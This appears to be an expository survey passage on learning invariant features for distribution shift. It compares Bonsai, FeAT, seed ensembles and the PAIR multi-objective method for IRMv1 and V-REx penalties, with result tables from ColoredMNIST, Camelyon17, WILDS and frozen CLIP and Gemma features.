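Several other methods train a second model on a first model's mistakes, but they keep only the second model. They assume that the easiest feature is the shortcut and the next easiest is the one to use. That assumption holds for ColoredMNIST, which was designed to make ERM fail.

To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues changed the noise levels so that shape predicted the label better than colour. One of the methods they tested on this inverse ColoredMNIST was PI, short for "predict then interpolate", which resembles Bonsai's discovery stage:

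| Method | ColoredMNIST (%) | Inverse ColoredMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 70.9 | 51.0 |
| ERM on frozen Bonsai features | 35.6 | 71.7 |
| IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| V-REx on frozen Bonsai features | 69.9 | 84.0 |

PI had the best result on the original task and by far the worst on the inverse one, although the inverse task is easier. If the first model already relies on shape, balancing its successes and mistakes cancels shape and leaves colour. Bonsai keeps the features from both rounds, and the penalty then selects between them using the environment labels. PI's failure on the inverse task is a better reason to use a penalty than the ColoredMNIST score alone, because PI does slightly better on ColoredMNIST without one.

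### On tumour images, most of the gain comes from the features

Zhang and colleagues then applied Bonsai to Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with images from five hospitals. They selected settings in two ways, with held-out images from the three training hospitals or with images from a fourth. The table gives test accuracy on the fifth hospital, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Training | Selected on training hospitals (%) | Selected on a fourth hospital (%) |
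|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 70.2 ± 8.7 |
| IRMv1 after an ERM warm-up | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 68.5 ± 6.2 |
| IRMv1 on frozen ERM features | 69.6 ± 10.5 | 70.7 ± 10.0 |
| ERM from two-round Bonsai, trainable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 74.7 ± 4.3 |
| ERM on two-round Bonsai, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.6 ± 2.6 |
| IRMv1 on two-round Bonsai, frozen | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 79.1 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx on two-round Bonsai, frozen | 77.9 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.7 |
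| ERM on three-round Bonsai, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 73.3 ± 5.3 |
| IRMv1 on three-round Bonsai, frozen | 72.7 ± 5.5 | 75.5 ± 3.8 |

With settings selected on the training hospitals, the frozen two-round features raise ERM from 66.6% to 78.2%. Adding the IRMv1 penalty on the same features changes the result by −0.2 points, or by +0.5 when the settings are selected on the fourth hospital. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Comparing only plain ERM with IRMv1 on Bonsai features would therefore credit the penalty with an 11-point gain that comes from the features. A fair test of a penalty uses ERM on the same features as the baseline.

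Freezing the Bonsai features helps here even without a penalty. ERM scores more than five points lower when training also updates them, probably because the model goes back to using whatever separates tumours most easily in the training hospitals.

The two-round combination scored 78.2%, while the models from the first three rounds scored well below that on their own (66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8%), so no single round accounts for the gain. A third round lowers the scores because the third model is weak, and the synthesis has to fit its poorer features into a representation of the same size.

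The synthesis is also sensitive to weight decay. With the benchmark's usual value of 0.01, the combined network reproduced the discovered models less accurately. ERM on its features scored 75.2%, and the standard deviation rose to 7.8 points. Values of 0.0001 and 0.000001 both worked well.

The poor results on frozen ERM features led Zhang and colleagues to conclude that ERM had not learned enough on this task. A later test by Chen and colleagues suggests another explanation. They fitted linear classifiers to a random part of the combined labeled data from the training and test hospitals. Accuracy was about 95% whether the features came from ERM, Bonsai or their own method. The images from the training hospitals may have raised all three figures. Still, the choice of features hardly mattered once some labels from the test hospital were available. Bonsai may help by making the useful features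 easier to pick up from the training hospitals alone.

Frozen Bonsai features also make the penalty weight easier to choose. Zhang and colleagues tried 15 weights between 0.5 and 1,000 for IRMv1 and V-REx. After an ERM warm-up, test accuracy varied erratically from one weight to the next, but on frozen Bonsai features it changed much more smoothly. Validation accuracy also predicted test accuracy more reliably there. Part of the improvement must come from the smaller variation between runs, since a standard deviation of ten points can make any curve look erratic.

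### Feature augmented training

Bonsai is expensive because every round trains a whole network and the synthesis trains another. The alternative from Chen and colleagues, *feature augmented training* (FeAT), keeps one network and adds features to it round by round. At the start of round $k$, the feature extractor $\varphi$ keeps its weights and gets a new, random linear classifier $w_k$. The loss for that round is

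$$\max_{i<k}\ \ell_{A_i}(w_k\circ\varphi)\;+\;\lambda_r\sum_{i<k}\ell_{K_i}(w_i\circ\varphi).$$

$\ell_S$ is the average loss on a set $S$ of examples. The *augmentation sets* $A_i$ contain the examples that the model of round $i$ got wrong, and $A_0$ is the whole training set. Reducing the largest loss among these sets pushes the network to learn new features. The *retention sets* $K_i$ contain the examples that the model got right. The old classifier $w_i$ must still work on them, so the network has to keep the features that $w_i$ relies on. Round 1 has no retention sets. The weight $\lambda_r$ balances keeping old features against learning new ones. After the last round, the final classifier is the average of all the $w_i$.

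Storing every set and classifier takes a lot of memory, so the experiments used a lighter version that keeps only the sets from the latest round. Chen and colleagues measured the cost on two WILDS datasets:

| Method | Tumour images, training time | Tumour images, GPU memory | Toxic comments, training time | Toxic comments, GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56 minutes | 23% | 24 hours | 36% |
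| Bonsai | 215 minutes | 52% | 58 hours | 64% |
| FeAT | 101 minutes | 52% | 28 hours | 56% |

FeAT took about half as long as Bonsai on both. It has another practical advantage, because the user can inspect the network after every round and stop when learning new features starts to destroy old ones. On ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues stopped when training accuracy and accuracy on the retention set added up to less than 130%. They tried the rule on the standard task and on a version in which shape is the better clue:

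| Task and round | Training accuracy (%) | Retention accuracy (%) | Sum | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, round 1 | 85.1 | | | 11.1 |
| Standard, round 2 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 160.0 | 70.6 |
| Standard, round 3 | 84.9 | 43.8 | 128.8 | 10.1 |
| Shape better, round 1 | 88.6 | | | 73.5 |
| Shape better, round 2 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 160.2 | 17.3 |
| Shape better, round 3 | 86.1 | 48.1 | 134.1 | 85.4 |
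| Shape better, round 4 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 106.4 | 12.5 |

The rule correctly keeps two rounds on the standard task and three on the other, but the margin is thin. The round it has to reject scores 128.8 and the one it has to accept scores 134.1, so a threshold of 125 or 135 would have got one of them wrong. The method provides no way to choose the threshold for a new dataset.

The test accuracies swing because the network relies on different features in successive rounds. In round 3 of the standard task, it appears to have gone back to colour. This is a natural result of keeping only the latest split, since colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the images that a shape model gets wrong.

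With frozen features on the standard task, IRMv1 scored almost the same with FeAT (70.6%) as with Bonsai (70.3%). In the version where shape was the better clue, IRMv1 scored 82.3% with FeAT and 76.7% with Bonsai. V-REx depended less on the features in that version, scoring 81.2% with ERM features, 82.6% with Bonsai and 84.7% with FeAT.

The results on six WILDS datasets are more mixed. Each dataset has its own measure, and higher is better for all of them:

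| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then IRMv1 | Bonsai, then ERM | Bonsai, then IRMv1 | FeAT, then ERM | FeAT, then IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | 74.3 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Toxic comments | 55.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Satellite images | 33.6 | 33.5 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Wildlife photographs | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Product reviews | 51.1 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
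| Cell images | 30.2 | 30.1 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 30.7 | 30.0 |

Bonsai did worse than plain ERM on four of the six datasets when ERM training followed, and the gain that Zhang and colleagues found on tumour images disappeared. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues trained each discovery round for 10 epochs and the synthesis for 20. Chen and colleagues gave all methods roughly the same number of discovery steps, about 10 epochs in total on the tumour images, and shortened the synthesis because they found that it overfitted. Bonsai may need more training than they gave it, but that is a real drawback, and the comparison shows how much the original result depends on the settings.

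On tumour images, the FeAT features again account for nearly all of the gain, and IRMv1 adds only 0.2 points. On toxic comments, the features or IRMv1 alone add about 13 points and both together add 15, so they seem to fix largely the same problem. That problem may be imbalance rather than a lack of invariance, because group DRO, which has no invariance penalty, reached 69.5% from the same ERM start. On the other four datasets, the best FeAT result in the table beats plain ERM by less than two points.

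Richer features do not contain less spurious information. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the environment from ERM features and from FeAT features. Accuracy on the satellite images was 56.2% with ERM features and 57.7% with FeAT features. On the comments, it fell slightly, from 82.2% to 79.6%. Both algorithms collect features without checking whether they are stable, so something else has to select the stable ones.

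### Combining networks that differ only in their random seed

A simpler way to collect features is to train the same network several times and join the results. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, did this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random seeds. A linear classifier then used their combined features to recognize plant and animal species in another dataset, iNaturalist:

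| Source of the features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | iNaturalist accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

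The wide network and the ten separate networks are equally accurate on ImageNet, but the separate networks are 11 points better on the new task. So the separate runs had learned different features, though these made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet.

Zhang and Bottou explain this by redundancy. Suppose a network already has features that predict the training labels as well as possible. Another feature that carries the same information cannot lower the loss, so weight decay tends to remove it. Under a new distribution, these features may no longer be interchangeable, and the discarded one could be the one that still predicts the labels.

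A small experiment supports the point about weight decay. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 94.9% accuracy with weight decay and 91.4% without. But when a linear classifier reused the network's features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.2% with features learned using weight decay and 49.7% with features learned without it.

Fine-tuning all the combined networks together on the new task loses much of the advantage, because the extra training again discards features that look redundant. Zhang and Bottou therefore fine-tune each network separately, and only then train a classifier on the combined features. Bonsai features are frozen for the same reason.

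These results do not apply directly to invariance penalties. The classifier in these tests learned from labelled examples of the new task, which someone training with a penalty does not have. Also, different random seeds produce varied features only where several features are about equally easy to learn. On ColoredMNIST, every run would probably learn colour first, and only a procedure that suppresses colour would strengthen the representation of shape.

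More recently, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that deliberately training networks to learn different features gives substantially better results than an ensemble with random seeds. The choice of optimizer was not enough on its own. Muon, which gives less prominent features a larger share of each update, still failed to learn the CIFAR features in one of the paper's tests.

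### Penalties on top of large pretrained models

Large pretrained models now supply rich features without any discovery rounds. On some older benchmarks, classifiers using these features are already so accurate that a penalty can improve them very little. One such benchmark is PACS, which tests whether a classifier can recognize objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a plain linear classifier on features from the largest version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, averaged 98.6% accuracy on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the domain made little or no difference for the largest models.

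Training such a model further with an invariance objective may make it lose what it learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that simply forcing CLIP's features to be the same across domains can do this, and notes that few researchers have studied the question directly. Freezing the features is again the safer option.

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, provide one of the few direct tests of penalties on frozen CLIP features. They used ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and selected settings with validation data that included other colour environments or group labels. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. The "projected" columns apply their own method first:

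| Objective | ColoredMNIST (%) | ColoredMNIST, projected (%) | Waterbirds (%) | Waterbirds, projected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| Fishr | 65.3 | 68.9 | 47.2 | 80.8 |

ERM on CLIP features does as badly on ColoredMNIST as a small network trained from scratch, so a high score on PACS does not mean that shortcuts are no longer a problem. The penalties greatly improve results on ColoredMNIST but make them slightly worse on Waterbirds.

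The projection uses pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same digit in red and in green. Bai and colleagues subtract the features of one image from those of the other, find the directions in which these differences are largest, and remove those directions before training. With 256 pairs, the projection alone raises ERM's accuracy on ColoredMNIST to 67.9%, higher than any of the three penalties reaches without the projection. On Waterbirds, the penalties do worse than ERM without the projection, but beat it by 9 to 11 points once the projection has removed most of the background. To get such pairs, the user must know the spurious feature and be able to change it, which the penalties don't require.

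Tests of concept directions by Karlekar and colleagues (2026) lead to a similar conclusion for language models. One task was to recognize harmful requests from the frozen activations of Gemma-2B, a small language model. In training, 95% of the harmful requests used role-play or other disguises, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. When the test data reversed this pattern, logistic regression scored 46.5%, IRM 47.5% and V-REx 47.0%. On WildGuard, a separate collection of prompts, all three scored about 66%, again within a point of each other.

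The frozen activations did contain a more useful feature. Karlekar and colleagues' own method, using only the direction shared by both environments, reached 81.5% on the reversed data and 79.7% on WildGuard. The version chosen for Gemma had no invariance penalty. The same approach reached only 44.5% to 51.5% on reversed data with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, so it does not work well on every model. But the Gemma result shows that a penalty can fail even when the right feature is available. As with the relative clauses in the grammar task, neither penalty can detect a classifier that recognizes only the disguise, however rich the representation is.

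## Treating accuracy and invariance as separate objectives

A fixed penalty weight sets the trade-off between risk and penalty throughout training, before anyone knows which combinations the model can reach. Multi-objective optimization keeps the two losses separate and adjusts the balance between them at every step. Chen and colleagues built Pareto invariant risk minimization (PAIR) on this idea.

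### When the gradients conflict

Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the risk $R$ and $g_2$ the gradient of the penalty $P$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the total loss $R+\lambda P$ changes the risk by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_1\|^2+\lambda\,g_1\cdot g_2\big).$$

The two gradients *conflict* if their inner product $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative. The penalty then makes the risk fall more slowly, or rise if $\lambda$ is large enough. *CORD* (2026), a method for combining two training signals for AI agents, uses the same definition of conflict.

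Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of seven penalties, including IRMv1 and V-REx, with the ERM gradient over the 50 epochs after the warm-up. They found that the penalty gradients conflicted with the ERM gradient across penalties and penalty weights.

Most of the tools for handling conflicts between losses come from multi-task learning, where a conflict is a nuisance because every loss should fall. An invariance penalty, however, has to conflict with the risk, because using the shortcut lowers the training loss. On ColoredMNIST, switching from colour to shape raises a model's cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.56, so a method that never lets the risk rise cannot make the switch.

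With more than two objectives, a single measure of conflict can be misleading. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) notes that the average inner product over all pairs of gradients can be near zero because the gradients are nearly perpendicular, because they are small, or because positive and negative products cancel. It therefore also tracks a "conflict energy" that counts only the negative products. Both measures depend on the lengths of the gradients, so a penalty with a tiny gradient appears to conflict little with the risk even if their gradients point in opposite directions.

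### What a fixed weight can miss

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model dominates it, and the losses of all Pareto optimal models make up the *Pareto front*. Suppose that training could produce three models:

| Model | Loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 0.58 | Total at λ = 0.8 |
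|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the shortcut | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mostly invariant | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Constant prediction | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, but no penalty weight makes the mostly invariant model the best choice. It has a lower total than the shortcut model only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.67, and a lower total than the constant predictor only if $\lambda$ is below 0.45. As $\lambda$ increases, the best choice switches directly from the shortcut model to the constant predictor at 0.58.

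On a plot of loss against penalty, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimizing the total finds the first model this line touches as the total increases. The straight line between the two extreme models passes through a loss of 0.574 at a penalty of 0.20. The mostly invariant model has the same penalty but a loss of 0.60, so it lies above that line, in a dent in the front, and one of the extreme models has a lower total whatever the weights.

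IRMv1 produces such a gap in the earlier example, where the best coefficient on a single shortcut drops sharply at a penalty weight of about 50. Every coefficient from 0 to about 0.117 and from about 0.685 to 0.70 is Pareto optimal in this example. But the best coefficient drops straight from 0.69 to 0.015, so no weight makes a value between 0.015 and 0.117 the best solution. Gradient descent can still stop at some of these values, which are local minima at weights below about 50.

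A fixed weight avoids this problem if the wanted predictor has zero penalty and the lowest risk of all zero-penalty models. Raising the weight then brings the best solution as close to the wanted predictor as the user likes. The problem arises when sampling noise gives the wanted predictor a small penalty while the constant predictor has none.

Other ways of combining the losses can select a model in a dent. One is to multiply each of the two losses by a preference and minimize the larger result. With preferences of 1 for the loss and 3 for the penalty, the shortcut model scores 1.50, the constant predictor 0.69 and the mostly invariant model 0.60, so this method selects the mostly invariant model.

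### A new direction at every step

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, looks for a step that lowers all the losses at once. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. The algorithm considers all weighted averages of the gradients and picks the shortest. For two gradients there is a formula:

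$$\alpha=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},\qquad d=\alpha\,g_1+(1-\alpha)\,g_2,$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0 if the fraction is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. The model then moves against $d$.

If the risk gradient is $(1,0)$ and the penalty gradient is $(-0.5,1)$, their inner product is $-0.5$, so they conflict. Here $\alpha=1.75/3.25\approx0.54$ and $d\approx(0.31,0.46)$. The inner product of $d$ with each gradient is about 0.31, so a small step along $-d$ lowers both losses at the same rate. A fixed penalty weight of 10 gives the direction $(1,0)+10\cdot(-0.5,1)=(-4,10)$, whose inner product with the risk gradient is $-4$, so a small step in the negative of this direction raises the risk.

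Here any fixed weight between 0.4 and 2 would also lower both losses, and the MGDA step is equivalent to a weight of 0.86. MGDA's advantage is that it recalculates the weight at every step, while a fixed weight that suits one point in training may be far too large at another.

MGDA still depends on the units of the penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 100 changes its gradient to $(-50,100)$ and the direction to $(0.79,0.40)$, which favours the risk much more. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this dependence on gradient scale among the method's limitations.

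A more serious limitation for invariance penalties is that MGDA stops wherever one of the gradients is zero, because $d$ is then zero too. When $d$ is zero, no small step lowers every loss, and the model is *Pareto stationary*. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but as Sener and Koltun note, the reverse need not hold. MGDA would stop immediately at a fully converged ERM model, whose risk gradient is zero, however large the penalty. It would also stop at the zero predictor, whose IRMv1 gradient is zero.

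The user therefore needs a way to say which Pareto optimal model to look for. In *exact Pareto optimal search* (EPO), which Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, describe, the user gives each loss $L_i$ a positive preference $p_i$. The solver looks for a Pareto optimal model at which

$$p_1L_1=p_2L_2=\dots=p_nL_n.$$

An objective with a higher preference must have a lower loss. With preferences of 1 and 3, the mostly invariant model in the table satisfies the condition because $1\times0.60=3\times0.20$. Unlike MGDA, the solver can let some losses rise temporarily. This "controlled ascent" lets it move along the front and leave an ERM solution that MGDA could not leave.

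### Putting the invariant predictor back on the front

A solver can only find trade-offs that its objectives allow. In the two-bit example where shape is wrong 10% of the time, the shortcut and invariant predictors both have an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but the shortcut predictor has a lower average risk. It therefore dominates the invariant predictor, which is not on the Pareto front of risk and IRMv1.

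Giving the environments different weights does not help either, because the invariant predictor has a higher risk in both environments than a predictor that uses a little colour. The invariant predictor has a risk of 0.180 in each, while $0.788x_1+0.074x_2$ has risks of 0.162 and 0.177.

Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty as a third objective and call the result IRMX:

$$\min_f\ \big(R(f),\ P_{\text{IRMv1}}(f),\ P_{\text{V-REx}}(f)\big).$$

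The table shows the effect among linear predictors of the two bits:

| Predictor | Average risk | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | On the front without V-REx | On the front with V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.162 | 0.00008 | 0.0007 | yes | yes |
| Shortcut | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0023 | yes | yes |
| Invariant | 0.180 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Zero | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Adding V-REx puts the invariant predictor back on the Pareto front, but the shortcut and the ERM solution remain there too, so the choice among the three still depends on the preferences.

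Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-bit data. It holds for squared error and logistic loss, with any shape-feature error rate strictly between 0 and 1, and requires only two training environments with different colour error rates. Among *odd* predictors (those whose output changes sign when both inputs do, including linear predictors), only the invariant predictor and the zero predictor satisfy both constraints exactly. They are also the only ones that satisfy the original IRM constraint. The proof assumes unlimited data.

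The restriction to odd predictors is necessary. A model that outputs $0.8x_1$ when $x_2=1$ and 0 when $x_2=-1$ depends on colour, yet its IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its risk is 0.34 in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is also zero. For squared error, the harm is limited, because the equations in the proof imply that the invariant predictor has lower risk than any other model that satisfies both constraints. A network could still get stuck at one of those other models.

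### How PAIR trains a model

The method has a *descent* phase and a *balance* phase:

1. Train with ERM alone for a set number of epochs.
2. Draw a batch from each sampled environment and calculate the risk, the two penalties and their gradients.
3. Multiply each loss by its preference and calculate its share of the total, $s_i=p_iL_i/\sum_j p_jL_j$.
4. Find non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for the three gradients, so that the combined step moves the shares towards equality. The loss with the largest share must not rise. The solver limits how fast the others can.
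5. Take the step, then repeat from step 2.

In step 4 the solver measures the distance from equality by

$$\mu=\sum_i s_i\ln(n\,s_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of losses. This is zero when all the shares are equal. Finding the weights is a small linear program with three unknowns, so it costs little. The gradients are the expensive part, because each loss needs its own backward pass through the network. Chen and colleagues usually calculate the weights from the gradients of the last layer alone.

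The default preferences are $(1,\,10^{10},\,10^{12})$ for the risk, IRMv1 and V-REx. V-REx gets the highest because it is easier to reduce. The penalties needed to match these preferences exactly are hardly attainable. At the shape-only cross-entropy of 0.56, making each loss multiplied by its preference equal requires an IRMv1 penalty of $5.6\times10^{-11}$ and a V-REx penalty of $5.6\times10^{-13}$. On ColoredMNIST, sampling noise alone gives a shape-only model a value of about $5\times10^{-6}$ for each penalty. In practice, the preferences therefore mean reducing both penalties as far as possible.

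For a model that relies only on colour, the V-REx term makes up nearly all of the preference-weighted total at the start of the balance phase, so the solver reduces it first. Chen and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that, just after the switch, the penalties received high weights while the risk kept a substantial one. The weight shifted further towards the penalties as the model approached the Pareto front.

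The descent phase is still necessary. In the one-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, a preference of $10^{10}$ balances risk and the IRMv1 penalty at a coefficient of about 0.00001. If the balance phase started from zero, the solver would keep the coefficient there, because adapting the weights does not remove the barrier between that point and the useful solution at 0.8.

Adam rescales each component of an update, which changes the direction the solver has chosen, so Chen and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with momentum after the warm-up on ColoredMNIST. The solver also requires non-negative losses. Squaring a noisy batch gradient overestimates the IRMv1 penalty, so the usual correction is to multiply gradients from two independent batches, but this product can be negative. On WILDS, Chen and colleagues multiplied negative estimates by a negative constant, whose size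 they tuned between 0.0001 and 1.

### A regression with a known answer

To test whether a model ignores an irrelevant input, Chen and colleagues built a regression in which the target is $\sin(X_1)+1$ and $X_2$ has no effect. They drew 2,500 training points from each of two environments. The environments covered different regions of the plane, but both included values of $X_1$ between −2 and 2. In that range, an invariant model's predictions should not change with $X_2$.

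IRMv1, V-REx and IRMX with fixed weights all recovered part of this pattern when each environment's points were sampled uniformly from a rectangle, but failed badly when the points came from two elongated normal distributions. PAIR came close to the correct pattern in both cases, although its error on points spread over the whole plane rose from 0.06 in the first case to 0.32 in the second.

These results come from plots of the best runs, without error bars. PAIR's results also involved a choice among six sets of preferences. The experiment shows that the solver can find a solution that training with fixed weights did not, but not how often it does.

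### Results on ColoredMNIST

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR on the standard ColoredMNIST and on the modified version with 10% label noise, where the two-bit shortcut exists. The figures are test accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Method | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
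| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR, gradients of the whole network | 68.6 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| PAIR, gradients of the last layer | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

PAIR clearly improves on IRMv1 in the modified task, by about seven points. But ordinary V-REx, with a single penalty weight, scores within a point of PAIR on both tasks, and their intervals overlap. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on different hardware, V-REx scored 68.6% and 83.5% on the two tasks, and PAIR scored 68.9% and 83.8%.

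Adding the IRMv1 penalty to V-REx with fixed weights lowered accuracy on the standard task from 68.6% to 65.8%. Most of PAIR's gain over fixed-weight IRMX therefore recovers accuracy lost by adding IRMv1.

In that comparison, the two penalties shared one weight. Chen and colleagues also tuned the weights separately, trying seven values for each penalty and six warm-up lengths, and later extended the range to $10^{12}$. They found no setting that beat PAIR at the same warm-up length, so PAIR saves a lot of searching, at least compared with IRMX. All these comparisons used validation data with the same distribution as the test data.

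V-REx alone does nearly as well as PAIR, but Chen and colleagues justify keeping IRMv1 with another experiment, in which they made the two training environments increasingly similar. V-REx lost accuracy faster than IRMv1, which they attribute to a vanishing gradient. For a colour-only model, however, both penalties shrink with the square of the difference between the environments, so that simple case does not predict V-REx's faster loss of accuracy.

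Chen and colleagues also repeated Zhang and colleagues' test, which starts from a network that already relies on shape. On the modified task, models trained with IRMv1 and fixed-weight IRMX lost this reliance, while those trained with V-REx and PAIR kept it. In the original test, V-REx had also drifted back to colour. Chen and colleagues used plain gradient descent because Adam keeps taking sizable steps even when the gradients are tiny. Some of the drift in the earlier test may therefore have come from the optimizer rather than the penalty.

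### Results on six WILDS datasets

Five of the six datasets and their measures are the same as in the tests of richer features. The sixth, the poverty task, is to estimate the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and its score is a correlation. The standard deviations come from ten runs on the tumour images, five on the poverty task and three on the rest:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX, fixed weights | PAIR |
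|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| Satellite images | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| Wildlife photographs | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
| Poverty | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
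| Cell images | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |

PAIR did clearly better than ERM on the comments and the satellite images, and clearly worse on the wildlife photographs and the cell images. On the other two datasets, their intervals overlap widely. PAIR had the best average rank of the nine methods compared, 2.17, followed by the data-augmentation method LISA with 2.67. But average rank ignores the size of the differences, so a difference of 0.1 points counts as much as one of ten.

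PAIR has a higher mean than fixed-weight IRMX on all six datasets, which would be unlikely if the solver made no difference, but the two methods' intervals overlap on every dataset. The second penalty matters more than the solver on the comments dataset, where IRMX scores eight points higher than IRMv1 and PAIR scores one point higher than IRMX.

Even the comparison with IRMv1 is not entirely fair. Most of IRMv1's scores come from earlier publications, while PAIR started with between 5,000 and 24,000 steps of ERM. In the 2023 study of feature learning, IRMv1 after an ERM warm-up scored higher on the tumour and cell images than PAIR did here. IRMv1 therefore probably collapsed on the cell images because of its training schedule. PAIR's scores are still higher than IRMv1's in that study by about six points on the comments and two points on the satellite images.

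Chen and colleagues checked two of the datasets with a wider search over fixed weights, using 0.01, 1 and 100 for each penalty:

| Dataset | Worst of nine settings | Best of nine settings | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 70.1 ± 2.1 | 74.3 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| Satellite images | 13.1 ± 1.6 | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |

Fixed weights come within about a point of PAIR when they are chosen well, but score more than 20 points lower on the satellite images when they are chosen poorly. Adapting the weights during training may therefore help mainly by protecting against a bad choice.

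### Is a preference easier to choose than a weight?

PAIR replaces the penalty weights with preferences, which the user also has to choose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal preferences are usually unknown, but argue that large preferences for the penalties are generally enough. They suggest that a user with records of earlier runs take the ratios between the final losses and set the penalties' preferences somewhat higher.

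An experiment on ColoredMNIST suggests that the preferences don't need to be precise. With the learning rate and a warm-up of 150 epochs held fixed, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of preferences. One likely reason is that most of these preferences set target penalties far below the sampling noise, so the model still cannot reach the target when a preference changes by a factor of 100.

On WILDS they did tune the preferences, keeping the one for V-REx at $10^{12}$ and choosing the one for IRMv1 separately for each dataset. The IRMv1 preference was $10^{12}$ for the tumour and satellite images, $10^{10}$ (the default) for the wildlife photographs and $10^8$ for the other three datasets. This search was coarse, with steps of a factor of 100, and probably took less compute than a search over two penalty weights. It is still a search, and the warm-up length, the learning rate and the correction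 for negative penalties also have to be chosen.

Chen and colleagues also proved that inexact preferences can be good enough. Their theorem replaces exact equality with a tolerance: any two preference-weighted losses may differ by at most $\epsilon$. For a finite set of candidate models with bounded losses, enough data guarantees that the best model on the training set is close to the best model overall. The required number of examples is

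$$\frac{32\,L_{\max}^2\,p_{\max}^2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2(m+1)|\mathcal F|}{\gamma},$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the largest loss and preference, $m$ is the number of penalties, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate models and $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of failure. The margin $\delta$ measures how clearly every candidate meets or misses the tolerance.

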